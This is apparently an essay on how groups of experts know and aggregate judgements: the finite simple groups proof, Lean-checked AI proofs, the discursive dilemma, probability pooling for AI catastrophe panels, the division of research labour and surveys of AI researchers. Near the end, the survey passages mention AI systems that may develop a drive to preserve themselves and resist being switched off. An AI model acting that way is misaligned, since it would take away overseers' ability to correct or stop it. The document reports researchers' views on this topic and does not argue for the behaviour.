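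### A proof of more than 10,000 pages

Some mathematical proofs are too long for one reader to check in practice, even though a proof needs no accelerator and a competent reader can in principle check every step. The best-known example is the classification of finite simple groups.

In mathematics, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements that meets a few basic conditions. For example, the eight ways of turning or flipping a square so that it still fits its outline form a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, roughly as prime numbers are of whole numbers. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of three well-understood families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The largest of these exceptions, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

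In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell use the historian Alma Steingart's account of how mathematicians proved this. More than a hundred people contributed, most of them after a special year on group theory at Chicago in 1960–61. Nobody was in charge, although Daniel Gorenstein proposed a 16-step plan in 1971 that structured the later work. Around 1980 he estimated that the proof took up 300 to 500 papers and 5,000 to 10,000 pages. By 1994 the estimate had risen to 10,000 to 15,000 pages.

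No one has read the whole proof, and even specialists could not follow some parts of it. A mathematician who reviewed a 260-page instalment admitted that he had neither read nor followed all the details. Gorenstein said that neither he nor the referee could follow another paper. The experts relied heavily on their opinion of the people who wrote the papers.

The proof still had a gap when Gorenstein announced, in a 1982 book, that it had been complete since February 1981. The part about a class called the quasithin groups rested on a faulty sketch. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a monograph of about 1,000 pages. The list of groups did not change, so the experts had the correct answer even though they were mistaken in thinking they had proved it.

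They also knew that the papers contained many smaller mistakes, which they called local errors and expected to fix with known methods. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof fixable if the relevant experts could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. Nobody could do this alone for the whole classification, because it covers too many areas, so whether the proof is fixable depends on who is still working in the field. The line between local and serious errors is also unclear, and a sceptic could say that calling errors local merely makes them sound less important.

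Mathematicians had a different argument against the possibility of a serious error or a missing group, which was that so many people had worked on the problem from so many angles that somebody would surely have noticed. People who follow the news can know in the same way that their country did not declare war last week, because they would have heard. But this reasoning works only if somebody reliable is looking, there has been time to find the problem, and the news would get out. Mathematicians do not systematically publish the errors they find in papers, and it is uncertain how many people were rereading hundreds of pages of finished work. John Thompson, a leading contributor, once considered whether he could find a group that everyone had missed, and his answer was "absolutely not. No chance." Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that around 1980 the experts may have been justified in believing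 that the proof had no serious errors but could not have known it.

The same caution applies to a panel that takes the absence of objections as support. If few people have the time or the data to check an estimate of AI catastrophe, a lack of objections is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

So who knows the classification theorem? Habgood-Coote and Tanswell answer by separating three things:

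- *Knowing that the theorem is true.* Anyone can know this by relying on the experts, if the experts' proof is good enough.
- *Knowing the proof.* This means understanding its shape and main steps and knowing how to carry them out. Gorenstein and perhaps a dozen others had a fairly detailed overview, but none of them could do all of it.
- *Knowing the theorem from having proved it.* Only the community did that.

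They hold that the community also knew the proof by 2004, provided that somebody understood each part and somebody understood how the parts fit together. They compare this with saying that NASA knows how to build a space shuttle, when one person knows the software and another the fuel. Such knowledge does not require a group mind, and they deny that group theorists are organized enough to have one.

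Knowledge of this kind can disappear as people retire, even if every page survives. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith told a journalist in 2015. Partly for this reason, Gorenstein and others had begun a shorter and more orderly version of the proof in the early 1980s. They expected it to fill 3,000 to 4,000 pages, and eight of its planned eleven volumes had appeared when Habgood-Coote and Tanswell wrote. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard complained that more than 30 years after the announcement, the proof available to non-experts still seemed to rely on papers that cited other papers that had never appeared.

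### What understanding adds when a computer has checked the proof

Buzzard's Xena project teaches mathematicians to use Lean, a language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. Once a proof passes, however long it is, no community of experts needs to vouch for its steps. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which had Lean code.

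One of OpenAI's computer-checked proofs established that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and its pure form leaves out matter particles. Five outside experts, led by the physicist David Gross, then examined the result. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were mainly checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

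The computer had confirmed that the proof was valid. Douglas and colleagues wrote on 25 November that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". There were two problems that a computer does not detect when it checks each step of a proof. The formal statement OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof was built.

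Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, shows how much a formal statement can differ from its description. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a version in Lean that looks similar but replaces exact equality with a subtraction whose result can never go below zero. The primes 3 and 3 then count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. For the number 20, the test subtracts 20 from 6, gets zero instead of minus 14, and passes. Six separate checking programs accepted the proof, correctly, because it does prove the statement as written. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers and found that the supposed solution was wrong for every one except the number 6.

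Someone therefore still has to understand what a computer has verified. They can often do this without following the proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter. Once somebody competent has confirmed that the statement means what it should, anyone can know that the theorem is true, even if nobody knows the proof the way group theorists between them knew theirs. Mathematicians would then be in the position of Hardwig's E, who knows that *p* is true because D does, except that D would be a computer.

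They would be unable to do much with the proof. People who understand a proof can see which assumptions it needs, reuse its methods elsewhere and recognize what is new in it. Goldman's experts can apply their knowledge to new questions, and a list of certified theorems does not give anyone that ability. People may not need it for well-posed problems, since an AI system able to prove one theorem can be asked for the next, but they would still have to decide which problems are worth posing and whether an answer applies to the case they care about. Douglas and colleagues accordingly plan meetings to help the wider community understand the new results.

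The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to understand the papers they submit. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), it says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission must include a video in which one of them explains the work.

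This is a sensible rule for papers that one person can explain. Nobody could have made such a video about the whole classification, and an ATLAS physicist would soon need colleagues to take over the explanation. A fairer rule for large groups would require each part of the work to have a member who can explain and defend it, and someone to explain how the parts combine. Outsiders could ask this of a panel on AI catastrophe. The panel needs this rule more than mathematicians do, because no computer can check its estimate line by line.

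## A three-judge court whose verdict depends on how votes are counted

A group in which every member can explain one part of an answer still needs a rule for combining the parts, and two sensible rules can turn the same opinions into opposite answers. Legal scholars noticed this in courts with several judges. In their standard example, a court must find a defendant liable for breach of contract if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and not otherwise. Three judges vote like this:

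| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has reasoned correctly from his or her own views. If the court counts the votes on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If it counts the votes on each premise and then applies the law, the defendant loses, because two judges think there was a valid contract and two think there was a breach, even though only Judge 3 accepts both premises.

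List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, took this example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, who drew attention to the problem in 1986. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), Vacca found a version of it in 1922 and Guilbaud another in 1952. Legal theorists call it the doctrinal paradox. Its broader name is the discursive dilemma, since it can arise in any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion.

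In another of List and Pettit's examples, three people who own a company together are deciding whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of them doubts a different one of these premises, so each premise wins by two votes to one, but all three vote against the sacrifice. If the group decides by its votes on the premises, it is committed to a conclusion that every member rejects.

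### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule does if it has to meet three conditions, which they call universal domain, anonymity and systematicity:

- *Universal domain.* The rule works whatever the members think, provided that each member's own judgements are rational.
- *Anonymity.* It gives every member's judgements the same weight.
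- *Systematicity.* The group's judgement on a statement depends only on the members' judgements on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

Rational judgements, whether a person's or a group's, are complete, consistent and deductively closed. For each statement, a rational person or group accepts either the statement or its denial, but never both, and also accepts whatever follows from the statements already accepted. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people that must judge at least two separate statements and whether both are true.

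The votes in the contract case prove it for three people. Two judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it does not accept "not both", so completeness requires it to accept "both". That implies there was a valid contract, which the court did not accept.

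The same argument covers larger courts with an odd number of judges. The extra judges are added in pairs, and in each pair one judge accepts both premises and the other rejects both, so every statement gains one supporter. With an even number of judges, the votes for "both" and "not both" can tie, and the court would again have to accept both statements or neither.

The theorem counts against the natural idea that a panel's view on a question simply sums up its members' views on that question. Suppose that Judges 1 and 2 had both thought the contract invalid. The vote on liability would still have been two to one against, but a court that voted on the premises would now have found the defendant not liable. We therefore cannot work out what such a court will conclude from the judges' votes on liability alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, call group beliefs "holistic"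 because whether a group believes one thing has to depend partly on what its members think about other things.

This is a good argument against the simplest summative view, but it does not show that groups have minds of their own. Anyone who knew the rule and all the judges' votes, on the premises as well as the conclusion, could work out the verdict. A group can also give up one of the theorem's conditions. List and Pettit admit that systematicity is the most controversial, and it is hard to see why a court should treat a premise and a conclusion alike.

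### The ways out and what they cost

A group can try to make its disagreements less troublesome by discussing them, which gives up universal domain. Majority voting gives consistent judgements if the members can line up so that, on every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the group's judgements are then those of the person in the middle. A panel whose members ranged from optimists to pessimists about every aspect of AI might line up like this, but specialists who each worry about a different aspect would not. List also points out in *Group knowledge and group rationality* that disagreement can remain widespread even in an expert committee without conflicts of interest.

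Another solution is to let one person decide, which gives up anonymity. The group is then as consistent as that person, but it loses what the others know. A milder version gives a chairperson the final say only when the votes conflict.

A group can also stay silent on questions that divide it. With three statements to judge, it avoids contradictions if it accepts only those that more than two-thirds of its members support. With ten, it needs more than nine-tenths. In the contract case, the court would not rule on any of the questions. List and Pettit think that most groups working this way would be unable to get anything done. They also mention that a group could accept contradictory statements or refuse to draw the conclusions its own statements imply, but neither option is much use to a group that has to act.

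The most promising way out is to treat some statements as more basic than others, which gives up systematicity. Under the premise-based procedure, the group votes on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the conclusion and takes no view on the premises. A premise-based verdict is easier to challenge because its reasons are public. A critic could dispute the court's finding that the contract was valid, for example, without guessing why the judges ruled as they did.

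However, somebody has to choose the premises. List imagines three experts on air pollution who vote on whether particle levels exceed a certain limit, whether levels above that limit significantly raise the risk of respiratory disease, and whether residents face a significantly higher risk. Expert 1 says yes to all three. Expert 2 accepts only that levels exceed the limit, and Expert 3 accepts only that such levels would raise the risk. If the panel votes on the first two questions and derives the third, it concludes that residents face a higher risk. If it votes on the first and third and derives the second, it concludes that residents do not face a higher risk and that levels above the limit do not raise it. The first choice of premises looks natural here, since one premise is about air measurements and the other about human physiology, but other questions may have no natural choice.

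A group that agrees on an argument can still vote on it at different levels of detail, and Bovens and Rabinowicz show in *Democracy and Argument* that the choice of level can change the verdict. Suppose that a dangerous AI system can reach criminals only through theft or careless release. One member of a three-person panel expects a theft, another expects a careless release, and the third expects neither. If the panel votes on each route separately, a majority rejects each one, and the panel concludes that criminals will not get the system. If it votes directly on whether criminals will get the system, two of the three members vote yes, and the panel concludes that they will.

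Members can also manipulate a premise-based vote. Judge 1 could keep the defendant from losing by pretending to doubt that there was a contract. The reply to Lackey was that members cannot bring about a conclusion at will when a fixed rule derives it from their votes. That reply assumes members vote sincerely, and an outsider usually cannot tell whether they do.

### Which procedure finds the truth more often?

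A consistent verdict can still be wrong. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare how often the two procedures give the right answer. Their example is a university department deciding whether to give a candidate tenure, which he deserves only if both his teaching and his research are good enough.

The argument starts from the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and voters make mistakes independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three voters is right about 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98 percent.

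A group can lose this advantage by voting on the conclusion. Suppose a candidate deserves tenure, and each voter has a 60 percent chance of being right about his teaching and an independent 60 percent chance of being right about his research. Each voter will be right about both only 36 percent of the time, so in a large department a majority will almost certainly vote against him. According to List, voters would have to be right about each of two premises more than 71 percent of the time for adding voters to make the group better at recognizing such candidates. With three premises, the figure rises to 79 percent. Under the premise-based procedure, anything above 50 percent is enough.

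Bovens and Rabinowicz nevertheless found cases in which voting on the conclusion gives the right answer more often. This tends to happen when there are few voters, they are not very reliable, and few candidates deserve tenure. Suppose, in their model, that half the candidates teach well enough and half, independently, do good enough research. If three voters are each right 60 percent of the time about each premise, the department decides correctly about 73 percent of the time by voting on the conclusion and 71 percent by voting on the premises. With 101 voters, the figures are about 75 and 98 percent.

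The small department's better result is less impressive than it looks, because only a quarter of these candidates deserve tenure. A department that rejected everyone without reading their files would be right 75 percent of the time. The conclusion-based procedure does well here because it leads to more rejections, including many for the wrong reasons. For instance, a voter may reject a poor teacher because he wrongly thinks the research is weak. If the department has to be right for the right reasons, the premise-based procedure is always better in this model. Whenever most voters are right about both premises, most are also right about each one, but most can be right about each premise without most being right about both.

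This is a reason not to judge an AI catastrophe panel's voting procedure only by how often it gives the right answer. If catastrophes are rare, a panel that always predicts no catastrophe will nearly always be right, but it will be wrong when its answer matters most.

### Leaving each premise to those who know it

So far every member has voted on every premise, including those outside their field. List proposes a distributed premise-based procedure, in which the group divides into teams of specialists. Each team takes a majority vote on its own premise, and the group derives the conclusion from the results. List sees a similar division of work in large physics experiments.

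Such a division has a cost as well as a benefit. People may judge a premise better if they specialize in it, but fewer people then judge each premise, so their individual mistakes are less likely to cancel out. List calculated how reliable specialists have to be for their smaller teams to do better than the whole group:

| Group and number of premises | If non-specialists are right 60% of the time | If non-specialists are right 75% of the time |
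|---|---|---|
| 50 people, 2 premises | 63.9% | 83.2% |
| 51 people, 3 premises | 66.8% | 87.8% |
| 52 people, 4 premises | 69.2% | 91.0% |

Fifty people who are each right 60 percent of the time do better to split into two teams of 25 if specializing makes them right at least 64 percent of the time. Real specialists may well achieve that modest improvement. But the table also shows that people who are already good at judging a premise have to improve much more to make up for the smaller size of their teams.

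Many panels have only one or two specialists in a field. On the same assumptions, a single specialist would have to be right more than 75 percent of the time to do better than a majority of eleven people who are each right 60 percent of the time. This comparison probably overstates the majority's accuracy, because people who have read the same things tend to make the same mistakes. It is still a reason for a panel to want several specialists on each premise.

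The procedure can also produce opposite verdicts depending on which judge is treated as the specialist on which question. If Judge 1 rules on the contract and Judge 2 on the breach, the court finds the defendant liable. If they swap, it finds that there was neither a contract nor a breach.

### The same problem with probabilities

Estimates on AI catastrophe are usually numbers instead of votes, but this does not by itself remove the difficulty. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) give the example of three economists who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each economist multiplies the first two figures to get the third. The panel's median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median of the GDP estimates is 2,900 billion. Averages do not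 match either, since the average output per worker and average number of workers imply a GDP of 3,090 billion euros, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

Probabilities are easier to combine in one respect, because if every member's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so do their averages. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* shows that the same kinds of conditions that leave a dictator as the only option for yes-or-no judgements allow averaging for probabilities. However, consistent averages may still combine what the members know rather badly.

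Suppose AI catastrophe happens if thieves steal a dangerous AI system (P) and governments fail to contain the damage (Q). Ann, a security specialist, thinks theft is likely but assumes governments would cope. Ben, a political scientist, expects governments to fail but assumes companies will keep their systems safe. Both treat P and Q as independent, so each multiplies the two probabilities to get the probability of catastrophe.

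| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average each column | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Average the premises, then multiply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Use Ann's P and Ben's Q | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Use Ben's P and Ann's Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Neither of them changes an opinion anywhere in the table, yet the panel's answer ranges from 0.01 to 0.81. The choice of procedure matters far more here than a large change of mind would. If Ann became certain that thieves would steal a system, her estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.09 to 0.10.

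Delegation gives the panel an answer of 0.81 even though both members answer 0.09, because each 0.09 combines a specialist's judgement with an amateur's guess. If Ann accepts that Ben understands governments better than she does, and has no special reason to doubt his estimate, she should adopt his 0.9 for Q, which makes her own answer 0.81 too. If she has good reason to doubt his expertise, the panel has the same reason not to delegate to him. So the panel's answer differs from its members' answers mainly because they have not yet learned from each other. This fits the view in *Group Agency and Epistemic Dependency* (Dewitt 2012) that individuals can also hold a belief credited to a group, since they can rely on the group as a source.

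Averaging the two final answers would make sense if the panel thought that either Ann or Ben was the better judge of both questions but had no idea which. Evidence that thieves had stolen a system would then be a reason to trust Ann, who also expects governments to cope. The third row of the table is therefore free of contradictions, even though 0.09 is not the product of 0.5 and 0.5. In the averaged opinion, theft lowers the probability of government failure from 0.5 to 0.18, although neither Ann nor Ben believes the two are connected.

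If the panel then learned of a theft, its earlier opinion would imply a probability of 0.18 for government failure. But Ann would still say 0.1 and Ben 0.9, so averaging their opinions again would give 0.5. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that averaging generally leads to this conflict, and that geometric averaging avoids it. This method multiplies the members' probabilities for each possible combination of P and Q, takes a root (the square root for two members) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For Ann and Ben, it gives a probability of 0.25 that P and Q are both true, although both of them say 0.09. Geometric averaging handles new evidence better, but like ordinary averaging, it doesn't take into account who the specialists are.

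A panel might instead report the range of its members' answers. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys this approach among others and concludes that no method suits every occasion. For Ann and Ben, the range would be misleading, since their final answers are both 0.09 and it would suggest that they agree perfectly.

### What delegation needs

Delegating to Ann and Ben works only if they are better judges of their own fields. People may specialize in a danger because it already worries them, and then spend years studying past failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that a recent and prominent failure can lead an expert to overestimate how likely such failures are. If the true probability of each premise were 0.5, the right answer would be 0.25, and delegation would give more than three times that. Averaging the premises would happen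 to give the right answer. A record of past forecasts on theft or government responses would be much better evidence of whom to trust than a job title.

The specialists also have to combine their answers. If two premises each have a probability of 0.9, it hardly matters whether they are independent, because the probability that both are true must be between 0.8 and 0.9. Independence matters much more when the premises are unlikely. If each has a probability of 0.1, the probability that both are true is 0.01 if they are independent, but can be as high as 0.1 if they tend to come true together. Theft and government failure could easily go together, for instance because a weak government is bad at preventing both.

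The usual remedy is to ask Ben instead how likely governments are to fail if thieves have stolen a system. The panel can then multiply his answer by Ann's probability of theft without assuming independence. But to answer well, Ben has to know something about what thieves would take and what they could do with it, and he may need to learn that from Ann. The panel cannot divide the work completely, because somebody has to understand how one specialist's answer affects another's question.

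AI risk researchers are already building methods of this kind. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts discuss and estimate each step on a path to harm separately. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes combining expert opinions about each factor and entering the result into a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others.

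These methods let outsiders inspect how a panel integrates its members' estimates, provided that it publishes the estimates for each premise, who made them and how it combined them. The panel should also choose its premises, specialists and rule before it sees the estimates. Otherwise, someone who already had Ann's and Ben's estimates could defend almost any level of alarm by picking a suitable way to combine them. The CMS physicists fixed their selection rules before looking for the Higgs boson for much the same reason.

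## How research communities divide their work: stomach ulcers and AI risk

A panel can assign different questions to different members, but in most research communities nobody has that power. Members choose their own problems, methods and theories, and philosophers call the resulting distribution of work the division of cognitive labour. Most of what anyone knows about AI catastrophe comes from such communities, so it matters whether they divide their work well and whether the result amounts to expertise.

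### Why someone should use the worse method

Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community can do better when some members pursue the less promising method. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs and use them to rule out structures, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist uses X-rays. But only model building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

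The argument relies on the fact that each extra person on a method usually adds less than the one before. Suppose there are six researchers. Method A succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ) if *n* people work on it, and method B with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). A is therefore twice as promising as B for a team of any size. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the community's chances are as follows:

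| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.788 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.200 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.825 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0.805 |

The best split puts four people on A and two on B. The fifth and sixth people would add less than 0.04 to A's chances, but they raise B's from 0 to 0.3.

The gain is small here because A and B often both succeed when one success would be enough. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that at most one method can work, so the two limits can't add up to more than 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, four people on A and two on B have a 0.79 chance of success between them, compared with 0.59 if all six use A. More generally, he showed that dividing the work is best when the community is large, when extra workers quickly improve a method's chances,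 or when the two methods are about equally promising.

People can work on B without believing it is better than A. A chemist can think that model building will probably fail and still build models because enough colleagues are already taking X-rays. But Kitcher points out that this makes sense only for someone who cares about what the community finds out, because a person who wanted only to hold true beliefs would have no reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false. He also thinks communities can benefit from stubborn people. Alexander du Toit, for example, kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent.

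### How credit spreads researchers out

Few researchers are likely to choose the worse method out of public spirit, but ambition may lead some to choose it anyway. Kitcher imagines chemists who want only to win a prize, and supposes that everyone working on a successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all six researchers in the example use A, each has a chance of about 0.13. Someone who switches to B has a chance of 0.20. A second person who switched would have a chance of 0.15, slightly less than by staying with A, so no one else switches. Researchers acting selfishly therefore split five and one, which is nearly the best division available.

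Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists credit a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He treats the rule as a way of allocating researchers among programmes. It works especially well when a second success adds little benefit to society, as when a second team finds a structure that is already known. An ambitious scientist then has little reason to crowd into the most promising programme, because a colleague will probably make the discovery first.

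However, this result depends on how prizes are awarded. The calculation for the six researchers assumed a separate prize for each method that succeeds. If there is only one prize, and each method is equally likely to have come first when both succeed, the lone researcher on B has a chance of only 0.12. That is worse than staying on A, so nobody switches. The philosopher Michael Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes a similar criticism that he and Ryan Muldoon made of both Kitcher's and Strevens's models, which is that small changes to two key assumptions overturn the results.

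Scientists who come second also get more credit than the priority rule implies. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, a study of races to publish in structural biology, found that the beaten teams received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, raises a more serious problem. If being first is what counts, few people will repeat other people's experiments, yet the case for the priority rule depends on first results usually being right.

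Kitcher also assumes that once one of his chemists proposes a structure, everyone can tell whether it is correct. Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe this way, so credit in this field may go to whoever first gives a persuasive answer.

### Ulcers and the danger of sharing results too quickly

A community can also divide its work well at first and then settle on one hypothesis too soon. The usual example is research on stomach ulcers. As philosophers have generally told the story, some doctors in the early twentieth century blamed ulcers on bacteria and others on acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings. His method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria, but the field believed him and concentrated on acid for three decades. In the 1980s Robin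 Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, a spiral bacterium that proved to be the major cause of ulcers, and they later won a Nobel Prize.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman thought that Palmer's study had been too influential, and in 2007 and 2010 he published computer models of how such a thing could happen. The earlier model works like this:

1. A few doctors use an old drug that cures 50 percent of patients. A new drug cures 50.1 percent, but all they know is that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9. Each starts with a random opinion about which.
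2. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that he or she thinks is better.
3. The doctors look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, and adjust their opinions by the laws of probability.
4. They repeat this until they have all gone back to the old drug or are all nearly certain that the new one is better.

If they all go back to the old drug, nobody collects any more evidence about the new one, and the mistake is permanent. Misleading evidence is common in this model. A doctor who gives 1,000 patients the new drug has about a 46 percent chance of curing fewer than 500 of them. When every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can make the whole group abandon the new drug at once. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, some of them will probably not see the bad results, continue with the new drug and eventually persuade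 the others. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections learned more slowly but were more often right.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a much wider range of settings. In a group of ten, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug cured 51 percent of patients, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference between the drugs, the fully connected group found the better drug in 99.12 percent of runs and the ring found it in every run, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20.

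The effect therefore matters only if there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it would be odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. A community could instead demand more evidence before it drops a theory, or rely on a few members who keep testing unpopular ones. Rosenstock and colleagues also mention a similar model in which well-connected groups do better because some participants are biased and only try to persuade the others. This is relevant to AI risk, since AI companies study the safety of their own products. Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a community divided can also delay its agreement on a theory that works.

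The ulcer story is itself doubtful. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the years before Palmer's study. Acid comes up in 145 of them, while only four mention bacteria as a possible cause, and one of those four discusses the idea in any detail. Most researchers seem to have abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers well before Palmer published.

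Scientists had several reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons could treat ulcers fairly well by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Many doctors blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. Radomski and colleagues add that sharing a flawed study widely also exposes it to more critics. An earlier paper that Palmer cited had warned about his method of staining samples. Radomski and colleagues searched only one database and one language, but their search is better evidence than the traditional story had. They doubt that anyone will easily find another historical case to replace the ulcer one.

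So the ulcer case is a poor illustration of Zollman's model and a better one of Kitcher's argument, since hardly anyone was working on the hypothesis that turned out to be right. Like the Chicago police in Lackey's example, the field also had several pieces of evidence that nobody put together. Researchers reported bacteria in the stomach both before and after Palmer's study, but treated the bacteria as accidental.

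### What AI researchers believe about the danger

The largest survey of AI researchers was done in 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for human researchers.

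One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more.

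These figures show what AI researchers believed three years ago, and it is unclear how much thought they gave their answers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, which may explain part of the gap. But they add that different wordings of the same question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

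In a much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts what they know about safety research as well as what they believe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Safety researchers made up 9.3 percent, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. Their average scores are consistent with a group of only seven people, so any comparison with them is unreliable.

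Field found two clusters of beliefs. The first is the belief that AI is a controllable tool. People who thought future systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think we could always turn them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. The second is the belief that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated scored 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry.

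Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of safety research:

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem: making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: keeping control of systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |

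Twenty-one percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and others knew a little about it, although Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it. Safety researchers, in turn, were somewhat less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts.

People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research, though people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Field also had respondents read a short passage, usually about the dangers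 of AI, and their opinions hardly changed.

### Division of labour or separate camps?

On a hopeful reading, this is specialization. Safety researchers know more about how future systems might go wrong, machine-learning researchers know more about how current systems work, and nobody has time to learn everything. Field's clusters also describe beliefs that tend to go together, and the respondents may not have formed two separate groups. Academics and safety researchers were fairly close on whether advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, with average scores of 3.35 and 3.71. Among all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

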